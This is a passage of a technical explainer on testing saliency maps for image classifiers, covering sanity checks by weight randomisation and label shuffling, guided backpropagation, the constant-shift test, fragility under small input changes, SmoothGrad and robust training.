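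The pointing game assumes that the network recognises an object by the object itself. A faithful map for a network that recognises trains by their tracks would lose points. It is safer to test this assumption first, for example by covering the dog and then the cat in an image that contains both, and recording both logits each time. If each logit falls only when its own animal is covered, the network uses separate evidence for the two classes, and their maps should highlight separate regions. Benchmarks that tile photographs into a grid provide many images with more than one class.

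The same check works on a photograph of a single dog. If covering the region that both maps mark lowers both logits, the overlap is genuine. If it lowers only one, the other class's map is suspect. If it lowers neither, the result is harder to interpret, because duplicated evidence, like the goldfinch's head and wing, can keep a logit high.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Williamson and colleagues left transformers for future work, and most recent studies of transformers test something slightly different. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) examined a popular shortcut for vision transformers. It applies the classifier's last layer, normally used only on the classification token, to every patch, which gives each part of the image a class score. In most of the classifiers they tried, the object's patches scored higher than the background on more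 than 90% of images. In two small DeiT classifiers this happened on less than 5% of images, and in the widely used CLIP-B/16 on 2%, so the map was bright nearly everywhere except on the object.

This tests only where the map is bright for the correct class, so a map that was bright on the object for every class would get a perfect score.

CLIP is a vision-language model. It turns images and texts into vectors and scores a text by how closely its vector matches the image's, so the "class" is a phrase such as "a photo of a husky". *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) shows how this can reproduce the husky and the flute. Suppose the photograph contains class A and someone asks for a map of class B, which is absent. If the method is linear in the text vector, as the paper argues most are, the map for B splits into two parts:

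$$V_B = \cos(\theta_{AB})\, V_A + V_{B \perp A}.$$

Here $\theta_{AB}$ is the angle between the two text vectors, and $V_{B \perp A}$ is the map for the part of B's vector at right angles to A's. If the cosine were 0.8, the map for "flute" would contain the husky map at 80% strength. The model's score for "flute" has the same two parts, so although the paper treats this as contamination, the map may faithfully reflect a score that the husky raised. As with logits, contrasting the two phrases would remove much of what they share.

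The evidence on whether the text steers such maps in practice is mixed. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about things an image doesn't show, reports several failed attempts to detect this from attention maps. Attention went to whatever was visually prominent rather than to what the question was about. Attention rollout ranked a related image and question above an unrelated pair about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but was unreliable for individual prompts. These were pilot experiments on a small dataset.

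By contrast, *MADPromptS* (2025) used CLIP to detect face morphs, which are blends of two people's faces, and found clearly different heatmaps for the prompts describing morphed and genuine faces. This shows that the prompt can change where CLIP's maps are bright, but because the heatmaps are averages over whole datasets, they don't show how much the prompt changes the map of any one face.

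## Testing whether the map depends on what the model learned

In a network with random weights and 1,000 logits, each logit still has a different gradient. Maps of those gradients differ from class to class and would pass a class-sensitivity test, although the network has learned nothing for them to explain. We therefore need a separate test of whether a map depends on what the network learned in training.

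*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. Both keep the input and the saliency method fixed, replace the trained network with one that lacks what it learned, and compare the two maps. If the maps are alike, the method can't help anyone find out what the trained network learned.

### Resetting the weights

The weight test goes through the network from the output down:

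1. Make a map of one input with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which computes the logits, with random numbers.
3. Make the map again and measure its similarity to the original.
4. Reset the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.

A variant resets one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which shows which layers the map depends on.

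Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they reset in 17 blocks. They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing pictures in the same format.

They measured similarity in four ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels in the two maps, and they computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch. The fourth measure correlates summaries of the edge directions in each map. When they compared 50 gradient maps with random noise, all four measures were very close to zero.

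### Shuffling the labels

For its label test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same architecture until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of them. A network can do this only by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The paper then compared this network's maps of test images with those of a network trained on the true labels. For example, if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

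| Method | Weights reset from the top | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signed correlation falls to zero, but the object's outline stays visible | Signs change, but the outline stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly any change | Some change, but the map still marks most of the digit |

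The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did the sharpened version of Grad-CAM that multiplies its map by guided backpropagation's. For an X-ray from a contest to predict children's ages from their bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. Grad-CAM's pass is not clear-cut, because its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed about as high as guided backpropagation's.

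### Why an edge detector is the right comparison

An edge detector marks sharp transitions in a picture. It uses no model or training data, so its output can't explain a classifier. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that this output looks very similar to the maps of several saliency methods. It also tends to highlight what seems relevant to the class, because objects have outlines. A reader who judges a map by whether it highlights plausible features could therefore accept one that doesn't depend on the classifier at all.

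Convolution itself explains part of the resemblance. Take a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. The gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is then

$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}.$$

In a uniform region of the image, the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs and the map shows an outline. This happens even if the weights $w$ are random, so a correct gradient map of an untrained network can look like a drawing of the object.

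Methods that multiply by the input also carry the image's own structure into the map. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the image still dominated the result.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient with one change. On the way back through a ReLU, the ordinary gradient passes wherever the ReLU was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the incoming signal to be positive:

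$$R_{\text{in}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{out}} > 0] \cdot R_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $z$ is the ReLU's input in the forward pass, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above. For the logit $2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, with both features positive, the gradient is (2, −3), and guided backpropagation returns (2, 0). It would still return (2, 0) if the 3 were 300. Wang and colleagues call this inability to show negative influence a clear drawback.

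The maps are much cleaner than plain gradients, which made the method popular. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, trace the clean look to a partial copy of the input image. They start with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer. It cuts the image into patches $y_j$ and applies $N$ filters $w_i$ to each, and the logit of class $k$ is

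$$S_k = \sum_{i,j} V_{ij,k}\, \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j),$$

where all the $w_i$ and $V_{ij,k}$ are random, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Guided backpropagation sends each patch the sum of the filters that responded to it, weighted by the positive $V$s. With many filters, the sum divided by $N$ settles down to its expected value:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_i \text{ReLU}(V_{ij,k})\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0] \;\approx\; \frac{s^2}{2\pi}\, \frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert}.$$

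The right-hand side is the patch, up to a scale factor. A filter responds only if its dot product with the patch is positive, so the responding filters add up along $y_j$ and cancel out in the directions perpendicular to it. The class affects the result only through $V$, and after clipping, the average of $V$ is the same positive number for every class. The ordinary gradient keeps the negative values, so the average of $V$ is zero and only noise remains.

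Small filters make this possible. Nie and colleagues estimate that, for a 3 × 3 colour filter, at most about a thousand filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, an untrained convolutional network with 256 filters reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat, while a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a shrunken photograph, the fully connected network didn't match the quality that the convolutional network achieved with 64 filters.

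In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. Trained first-layer filters respond to edges, so smooth patches disappear, and higher layers filter out more. On VGG-16, Nie and colleagues found that two neurons in the first fully connected layer had nearly the same distribution of incoming weights. They infer that the map is almost the same whichever neuron it starts from, and therefore almost the same for every class. To check this, they altered a panda photograph imperceptibly until the network classified it as "busby". The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

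They also mixed trained and random layers. With the convolutional layers trained and the fully connected layers random, the map looked almost the same as with every layer trained. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map. So guided backpropagation does depend on the learned weights that filter the picture, but hardly on those that turn the filtered picture into a class. Adebayo and colleagues made the stronger claim that its maps barely change whichever layer is randomized, though they tested different networks.

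### Lost signs and shared zeros

The first objections came from Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients. Their 2018 paper, *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, answered an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which had reported a correlation of nearly 1 between maps from trained and randomised networks on MNIST.

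Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Since integrated gradients with a black baseline always score black pixels zero, the two maps share a large block of ties at the bottom of the ranking. If a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other absolute scores are unrelated, Spearman's correlation for a large image is about

$$\frac{3p}{3p + (1 - p)^2}.$$

This comes to 0.86 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.8$. Two maps that share only the black background would therefore look almost identical by this measure.

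Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 images. When they excluded the black pixels, whose value is zero, the correlation between absolute scores fell to about 0.4. They got nearly the same correlation, 0.424, by multiplying each image by two sets of random numbers, so the remaining correlation comes from the factor $x_i - b_i$ in the formula. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to 0.0 even with the black pixels included.

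A heatmap of absolute values also hides changes in the sign of the scores. Sundararajan and Taly gave positive and negative scores separate colour channels and found that the scores for parts of a handwritten 8 changed sign as the weights were randomised. The sum of the scores also fell towards zero, because a randomised network no longer gives the original label a high logit. Rescaling the heatmap to the full range of brightness hides this fall.

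Critics of the test don't claim that integrated gradients are trustworthy, only that the test hadn't shown them to be untrustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports correlations both with and without the scores' signs, and the two sides now agree about the numbers. The signed scores depend heavily on the network's weights, but a heatmap of their absolute values looks much the same for a random network. The signed scores therefore pass the test, but this is little help to a reader who has only the unsigned heatmap.

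### How the task affects the result

In MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the picture. A map of a good classifier should mark the digit, and a map of a random network may well mark it too, since there is nothing else to mark. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task confounds the comparison in this way, and that ImageNet photographs with one centred object have the same problem. In their causal version of the test, the effect of training on the map $g$ of an image $x$ is an average over tasks $t$:

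$$\sum_t \big[ g(x, f_t) - g(x, f') \big] \Pr(t \mid x),$$

where $f_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $f'$ is an untrained one. The original test looks at a single, natural task. Yona and Greenfeld built others in which a trained network has to ignore part of what is visible:

- Half of the MNIST images lose their bottom half, and the network has to say whether an image is complete.
- Each MNIST image has a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added to it. One network learns to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with an accuracy of 99%.
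- Two small ImageNet pictures stand side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a certain group of five classes determines the label. An 18-layer ResNet reached an accuracy of about 77%.

Guided backpropagation passed in every case. In the printed examples, it marks the added shape for one network and the digit for the other. In the pairs of pictures, it marks only the espresso once the ResNet has been trained on the task. For an untrained ResNet and one trained only on ordinary ImageNet, the maps mark both pictures.

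The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on training. It also fits the finding of Nie and colleagues that trained convolutional layers filter the picture. For an ordinary photograph of one object, however, guided backpropagation's maps still don't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld instead conclude that if both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass once the task is suitable, the test may be too weak to help choose between methods.

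Their criticism of the weight test also applies to the test with shuffled labels. A network that has memorised random labels for MNIST digits must have used the strokes, because the background is blank. A faithful map of that network would therefore mark the digit, as it would for a network trained on the true labels.

The result also depends on the network's architecture. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to networks that find objects and draw boxes around them. On 15 images, they rated by eye how much the maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation gives the same map as the gradient on that network. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard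 pattern that raised the SSIM.

### What resetting the top layers leaves intact

The objections so far were made in defence of particular methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) question whether a bigger change in the map means a better method. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation do badly on the test that resets the weights, but clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on a test that blurs the regions each map marks and measures how far the output falls.

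Part of the explanation lies in SSIM. For corresponding patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Independent noise has a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor tiny. A method that returned random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so they also score well, and the test can't separate the effect of the reset from the noise in the method.

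The other part concerns the network. Suppose the lower layers $\phi$ are still trained and only the upper layers $h$ are random, so that the output is $h(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the whole network can't either, whatever $h$ is. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after $h$ is randomised. Binder and colleagues kept the trained layers of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest. Their maps still marked a flagstick and a golf ball as relevant, and a lawn and the surface of a lake as irrelevant.

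Strongly active channels also tend to keep their influence when the weights are randomized. In the theorem of Binder and colleagues, two equally large groups of channels feed a neuron through random weights with mean zero. If one group is at least ten times as active as the other and its total contribution is positive, the theorem gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

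Networks with skip connections change even less. When Binder and colleagues reset a single layer in a 34-layer ResNet, the 1,000 logits stayed strongly correlated with their old values, because the skip connection carried the signal around that layer. A faithful map should also change very little in this case. To do better on the test, a method would have to become less faithful, for instance by adding noise.

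Binder and colleagues agree that a map should respond to the model's parameters, but they object to ranking methods by similarity scores and want the test to give only a yes-or-no answer. This seems right, although they acknowledge that their other evidence is also imperfect, because blurring parts of a photograph creates unnatural inputs.

### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two fixes for the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before each comparison and resets the layers from the bottom up.

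On ImageNet, the averaging made gradient-based methods look much worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on an 18-layer ResNet, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of pixels altogether. It resets all the weights at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

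$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i.$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map after the reset, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels whose scores fall into bin $i$ of a histogram. A positive value means that the map became more disordered after the network was reset.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently the best, and none of the maps became as disordered as random scores, even when every weight was reset. They conclude that all ten underperform in absolute terms.

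That goes too far, because a correct gradient map of an untrained convolutional network contains edges and shouldn't be expected to look like pure noise. The histogram also ignores where the scores are. If resetting the weights moved the bright region from a bird to the sky without changing its shape or brightness, the measure would still be zero. Efficient MPRT avoids SSIM's bias towards noise, but it can miss the kind of change the original test was designed to detect.

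### Reading a pass or a failure

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition, which even the most naive explanation method should meet. A pass shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that it is faithful. For example, if a method passes by signed rank correlation, flipping the sign of every score in its maps leaves the correlation between them unchanged. The flipped method therefore passes too, although it presents evidence for the class as evidence against it.

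A failure is informative only if the reset changed the network. Anyone who runs the test should reset every layer and confirm that the logits no longer resemble the old ones. When comparing the maps, they should keep the signs of the scores and leave out pixels that score zero by construction. It also helps to use an image that contains something the trained model ought to ignore. If the maps remain alike under these conditions, the method is unsuitable for finding out what this model learned from images of this kind.

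The map of the untrained copy is worth keeping because it shows which bright regions appear even without training. If the maps of the wolf classifier and its untrained copy both highlight the snow, the highlighting is not evidence that the classifier learned to rely on snow.

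## Testing whether the map is stable

A map can change with the class, depend on the trained weights and still be an accident of one particular photograph. Suppose that noise too faint to see moves the bright region from a bird's head to its wing, while the network goes on answering "goldfinch" with the same confidence. A reader who had cited the head as the reason for the answer would have to think again. This is how to test for it:

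1. Make a map of the input for the predicted class.
2. Make several copies of the input with small changes, such as faint noise.
3. Discard any copy for which the prediction changes or the logit moves much.
4. Map the same class on the remaining copies, with the same settings.
5. Compare each map with the original by rank correlation and by the share of the top $k$ features they have in common.

Methods that sample at random, such as LIME, also need a comparison between two maps of the unchanged input. Any difference between these maps comes from the sampling.

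The third step is included because a map should change when the decision does. Nielsen and colleagues want a map to stay the same under small changes to the input that don't affect the decision, but to change under equally small ones that do.

The stability score also depends on how the input is changed. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) argues that random noise may produce inputs unlike any the model was trained on, and that stability scores are higher when the changes keep the input realistic.

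### Faint noise and the top 1,000 pixels

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou ran the best-known experiments in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly, and computed saliency maps for them with the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. In the simplest experiment, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The predictions stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. But for all three methods, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000.

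That number overstates how much the maps visibly change. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the top 1,000 are the top 2%, and if a neighbouring pixel replaced each of them, the overlap would be zero but the heatmap would look the same. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and disturbed only local areas. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against interpreting single pixels, but much weaker evidence against interpreting broad regions.

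### Corners and curvature

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to the shape of the network's function. The gradient is at right angles to the function's contours, the lines along which the output stays constant. They argue that a deep network's decision boundary consists of many nearly flat pieces, and that near a place where two pieces meet, a small change to the input can sharply change the gradient's direction.

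The function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ is about the smallest example. A network can compute it as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and its contours are right-angled corners. Compare two inputs on either side of a corner, both with an output of 1.01:

| Method | Map at (1.01, 1) | Map at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
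| Shapley values, baseline 0 | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |

The first two methods move all the credit from one feature to the other, although the inputs differ by only 0.01 in each feature.

For a smooth function, curvature measures how fast the gradient turns. If $H$ is the table of second derivatives (the Hessian), then for a small change $\delta$,

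$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta.$$

A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient map is the same for every input. In a ReLU network, $H$ is zero inside each linear region, and the gradient changes only at the boundaries between regions.

Ghorbani and colleagues also blame the number of pixels. They consider a single unit, $f = g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a smooth curve. A small change alters each pixel's score by the relative amount

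$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}.$$

The product $w \cdot \delta$ is a sum over all pixels, so changes that are invisible one by one can add up, and the more pixels there are, the larger the sum can get. In line with this, they found maps of CIFAR-10's tiny images more stable than maps of ImageNet photographs. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, use the same one-unit model to derive a limit on how far the gradient can move:

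$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \sup|g''| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert.$$

However, the one-unit model can't show the bright region moving, which is the change that matters most to a reader. The relative change in the formula is the same for every pixel, so the whole map gets stronger or weaker together, and the ranking of the pixels by absolute score doesn't change. For the bright region to move, the network needs at least two units with different weights, as in the max function.

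Two units are also enough to explain why the map can change while the prediction stays the same. In the one-unit model, the input change that most alters the map also most alters the output. With two units, these changes can differ. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the directions of the two changes in a real network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and describe them as orthogonal (at right angles).

### The constant-shift test

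A map can also change because of how a program stores its images. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues built two networks for MNIST's handwritten digits. The first takes images in which black is 0 and white is 1. The second takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black is −1 and white is 0.

The two networks have the same weights and differ only in the constants (biases) of the first layer. A neuron there computes $w \cdot x + b$. If every image shifts by $m$, changing the constant to $b - w \cdot m$ cancels the shift:

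$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b.$$

Everything after this point is identical, so the networks have the same output and gradients for every image. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the maps should therefore match, a requirement they call input invariance.

The model $f_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ computes a class score from two pixels. For an image whose first pixel is white and second is black, it receives (1, 0) and returns 2. A second model, $f_2 = 2x_1 + x_2 + 3$, receives the same image with 1 subtracted from each pixel, (0, −1), and also returns 2. But gradient × input gives (2, 0) for the first model and (0, −1) for the second, so the white pixel no longer gets any credit and the black pixel now counts against the class.

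Kindermans and colleagues found the same split in a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and an accuracy of 98.3%:

| Method | Maps of the two networks |
|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Same |
| Gradient × input | Different |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Different |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of the darkest value in the data | Same |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Different |
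| PatternAttribution | Same |

(PatternAttribution is a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that takes its reference point from the statistics of the data, so the reference point shifts along with the images.)

The results in the table differ because the baselines differ. An input of zero represents black for the first network and white for the second. Gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation have no explicit baseline, but they implicitly compare each input with zero. In the two-pixel example, the scores (2, 0) show how the image differs from an all-black one, and (0, −1) show how it differs from an all-white one. Each map is correct for its own baseline, but the heatmap doesn't show which baseline was used.

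Choosing the darkest value works only if the shift is the same everywhere. When Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to every image, integrated gradients gave different maps for the original and shifted images with every baseline they tried. Moving the baseline by the same $m$ as the images always works for shifts, because $x - b$ doesn't change. This requires knowing what the software did to the images before passing them to the network. For example, many programs subtract the average colour, so a baseline of zeros represents a uniform image of that colour rather than black.

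Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method can be trusted. Guided backpropagation passes because the two networks share their weights and activations, but its maps hardly change with the class being explained.

### The map or the network

In the constant-shift test, the networks are equivalent, so the difference between their maps must come from the method or its baseline. With noisy photographs, it is harder to tell whether the method or the network is responsible. Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods they tested. They argue that a gradient map describes how sensitive the network is at one exact input, so the maps from before and after a change can both be correct, and if they differ, the network itself is fragile.

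This defence holds for the gradient. At (1.01, 1), changing $x_2$ by 0.001 does not change the max function's output. But raising $x_2$ by more than 0.01 does, and few people who ask why a network output "goldfinch" want an explanation that holds only for tiny changes to the input.

The defence works less well for integrated gradients, which are supposed to divide the output among the inputs. Shapley values divide the same output, from the same baseline, into nearly equal halves on both sides of the corner, so a map of contributions doesn't have to jump when the function is a max. Integrated gradients jump because the straight path from the baseline stays on one side of the corner.

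*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives the general reason. Methods that remove features, such as occlusion and Shapley values, use only the model's outputs, so their maps are stable if the output changes gradually. Gradient methods also need the gradient to change gradually. The max function fails this second condition because its gradient jumps, even though its output changes gradually. The paper concludes that, for removal-based methods, the stability of the map "in some sense reduces to model robustness".

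### What SmoothGrad gains and loses

If the gradient jumps about, one can average it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, began by following the three colour derivatives of a single pixel as a photograph changed gradually into a copy that looks the same to people. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives swung widely, even in comparison with the largest derivative anywhere in the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that these swings were essentially meaningless, and proposed averaging over $n$ noisy copies:

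$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" proposes averaging the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image. It recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range, and reports little further improvement beyond about 50 copies.

With enough copies, the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average output:

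$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \epsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \epsilon)\big].$$

SmoothGrad is therefore an accurate gradient map of a blurred version of the model, in which the corners are rounded. This is why it gives almost the same map on both sides of the corner in the max example. The blurring is also the method's drawback. Noise of 10% moves a typical pixel by about 25 brightness levels, so the map describes how the network behaves around visibly grainy photographs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the scores slightly less precise as local attributions, which understates the loss. If the network really is fragile at this input, a smooth map also hides this.

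The noise can also push pixel values out of range. For a black pixel, half of the noisy values fall below the valid minimum. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range values add noise to the map, and adjusts the sampling to reduce it.

Smilkov and colleagues could not measure whether the smoother maps were more faithful. They inspected 200 photographs and found SmoothGrad's maps more visually coherent than those produced by the gradient and integrated gradients, which is a judgement of plausibility. They also acknowledged that the scattered pixels in the original maps might be central to the network's decision. Kindermans and colleagues add that SmoothGrad inherits any failure of the underlying method in the constant-shift test, because averaging does not change the baseline.

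Noisy copies can also produce a guarantee. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, mark the top $K$% of pixels in the map of each copy and keep the pixels that make the cut in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies. With a confidence that the user chooses, these pixels will stay marked under any change to the image whose total length (the square root of the summed squares) is below

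$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This works for any method. They compared 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, and layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE offered the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness.

The guarantee covers only very small changes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is about 0.17. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, each value changes by about a ninth of one brightness level, compared with 8 levels in the SqueezeNet experiment. The guarantee also applies to the map produced by the vote, not to the original map.

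### What robust training gains and loses

The other remedy is to change how the network is trained. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) adds a penalty to the training loss when small changes to the input change the integrated gradients map. In one example, after an image was altered to disturb the map, only 0.1% of the map's top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for the ordinary network, compared with 58.8% and 60.1% for two networks trained with the penalty.

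Adversarial training has a different aim, which is to keep the prediction the same under small worst-case changes. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) distinguishes this prediction robustness from attribution robustness, where the map stays similar, and notes that some training losses bring both. Bhusal and colleagues found that it is not so simple. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. Under random noise, maps from the second kind of network were more stable than those from the first, and the blurring layer helped further. But a measure called relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits, got worse. These are the results for gradient maps, where a lower score is more stable:

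| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, stability score | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, stability score | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, stability score | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the maps may fluctuate even when the logits barely move. Part of the effect could be arithmetic, because adversarial training makes the logits move less, and dividing by that smaller change gives a larger score. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the error rate rose from 3.7% to 29.2%. The blurring layer raised it to 33.4% and never brought the stability score back to the level of ordinary training.

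Robust training also doesn't explain the old network's decision, because the stable map it produces belongs to a new network.

### Transformers, and how cheap stability is

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, and the results don't carry over reliably. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight networks, most of them transformers. Methods from the Grad-CAM family were not very stable on transformers with global attention, in which every patch can draw on every other. Attention rollout was consistently stable but poor at locating objects. (Of the eight networks, it could run only on the vision transformer ViT-B/16.)

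Training can also make maps more stable. Flipping a photograph horizontally should flip its map, and *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains vision transformers to rely on consistent evidence when images are transformed in such ways. On 100 ImageNet classes, the stability score rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.15 to 0.23 for the larger ViT-L/16, with a small loss of accuracy.

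Rollout's good result shows why nobody should choose a method by stability alone. It ignores the class and most of what the transformer computes, so it has less to be unstable about. An edge detector would do well too. The same problem affects Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, who score stability under everyday disturbances such as sensor noise, duplicated features and retraining. If $\Delta$ is the average distance between the original map and the maps after such changes, the score is

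$$\frac{1}{1 + \Delta}.$$

They report that SHAP and integrated gradients are often unstable on images, brain recordings, motion data and electricity demand, while measures such as mutual information, the overall statistical dependence between a feature and the output, are more reliable. But mutual information describes a whole dataset, so a small change to one input can hardly affect it. As they acknowledge, it also doesn't explain individual predictions.

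### When someone else made the map

People can also deliberately manipulate a map so that it highlights a misleading region while the prediction stays the same. Someone who sees only the finished heatmap can't detect this. If the map comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, such as a lender defending a loan refusal, it deserves about as much trust as that person's word.

To test whether a map is stable, the reader needs the model, the original input from a source they trust, and the settings, including the baseline and any shift applied to the data. They can then remake the map and make others from slightly changed copies of the input. If they can't get access to the model, an independent auditor should do this for them. A region that stays bright across the copies is worth investigating further, but one that appears in only one map shouldn't influence a decision.

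## Testing the map by removing the features it marks

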